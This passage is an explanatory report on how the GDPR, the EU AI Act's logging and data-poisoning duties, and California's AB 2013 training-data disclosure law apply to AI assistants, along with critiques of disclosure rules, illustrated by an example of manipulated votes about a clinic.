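People can also have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when an organisation no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. User 2093 could ask the operator to erase both her message and the note based on it. Marking the note as revoked would not erase it, and agents often still act on facts marked this way. A manipulator might also request erasure to destroy evidence, but the GDPR lets organisations keep data they need for legal claims.

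It is less clear whether this right extends to a model's weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that training on personal data does not automatically leave a model anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

The EU adopted these rights in 2016. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a wider package on digital rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the same package led to amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

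### Feedback loops, poisoning and logs in the AI Act

The AI Act's duties on logging, feedback loops and data poisoning apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. An assistant that answers questions about a clinic's opening hours would probably not qualify, but one that decides which emergency patients to treat first would.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces that part of the Act, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If honest users upvoted the false claim about Harbour Clinic and training made it more common, that could be a feedback loop. Where appropriate, these developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, such as one person upvoting the claim from fifty accounts.

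High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Companies generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says the logs typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. They could help an investigator, but Article 12 does not require them to include contributors or derivation links. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces.

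The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. Systems already on the market by the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

| Requirement | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, feedback loops and data poisoning | High-risk uses such as hiring and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
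| Logging, feedback loops and data poisoning | High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Public summary of training data | General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Public summary of training data | Older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 |

The training-data summary applies to the models behind most assistants, whether or not they are high-risk. In the Commission's template for the summary, developers state whether they trained the model on data from people's use of it or of their other services. They describe this data in general terms, without identifying individual contributions. The summary does not cover pages that an assistant retrieves or memories it saves unless the developer also trains on them.

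### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points and whether the data includes personal information. The law defines training to include fine-tuning, so it appears to cover feedback training too.

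In OpenAI's summary, the votes about Harbour Clinic would come under "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named specific datasets. ECJ Law points out that a developer might claim to satisfy the rule on sources by giving a bare list or naming only the broker that sold it the data.

xAI, the developer of Grok, is challenging the law in court. It argues that the required disclosures would force it to speak and would reveal trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block enforcement against the company while the case continues. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that an appeals court heard the dispute on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime.

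None of these European or Californian laws expressly requires a general assistant to keep a source label when it rewrites a claim, or requires its operator to check whether fifty contributors are separate people. They also don't require the assistant to tell a user which report sent her to the wrong clinic.

### Three gaps in disclosure rules

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that rules like these fail in three ways. They call one the specification gap, because the information a law requires may not be enough for its purpose. To show this, they distinguish several levels of disclosure. The table applies these levels to the votes about Harbour Clinic and adds the likely risk to the voters:

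| Level | What it would show | Risk to voters |
|---|---|---|
| Description | That the developer trained on users' ratings | Very low |
| Membership query | Whether a particular message or rating was in the data | Someone with a copy of a message could confirm that its author's data was there |
| Sample | Some of the ratings, perhaps none about the clinic | High for the people in the sample, unless the developer removes identifying details |
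| Full access | Every rating | High for everyone, unless the developer removes identifying details |

A user who wants to check whether a developer trained on her personal information needs at least a membership query, which tests whether specific data was in the training set. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires one. But if anyone could run these queries, an employer who has seen a worker's complaint could check whether she gave it to the assistant. A safer tool would return results only to users who prove that they own the account the data came from.

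The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone can make them disclose accurately. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, so California would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A full disclosure could expose a developer to much larger copyright or privacy claims, so breaking the rule may cost less. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

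Even with an enforcer, outsiders may be unable to check a summary. Shen and colleagues compare this with food labels in the United States. In 1994, a federal agency sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped such sampling. The same difficulty arose in a recent copyright case over AI. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, Meta disclosed that it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge doubted this, but a reader of a public summary would have had even less information for assessing the claim.

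The impact gap remains even if a disclosure is complete and accurate. Consumers may not understand the disclosure, or may have no better product to switch to if all developers use similar data. Companies can also comply while telling readers little. In its AB 2013 summary, for example, Google covers its generative AI services together and says the datasets "may include" copyrighted material.

This argument is based mainly on the wording of the laws, companies' first summaries and experience in other industries. Shen and colleagues wrote just after AB 2013 took effect and did not measure whether it changed what developers or users did.

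Supporters say even basic disclosure is useful. California argues that the summaries help people compare products and identify possible sources of a system's biases. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes transparency laws as a way to break technology companies' monopoly on information about their systems. AI researchers who support the law add that secret training data can conceal personal information, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Without exposing any contributor, a broad summary can at least alert users that a company trains on their conversations, and they may then be able to opt out.

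Shen and colleagues recommend disclosure with clear goals, a standard format, an agency with enough money to enforce the rules, and support for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can interpret the information. An auditor bound by confidentiality could also examine details that a public summary must omit, such as the individual votes about Harbour Clinic. The auditor could report that 49 of the 50 votes came from accounts opened on the same morning, without revealing that the other came from a patient.
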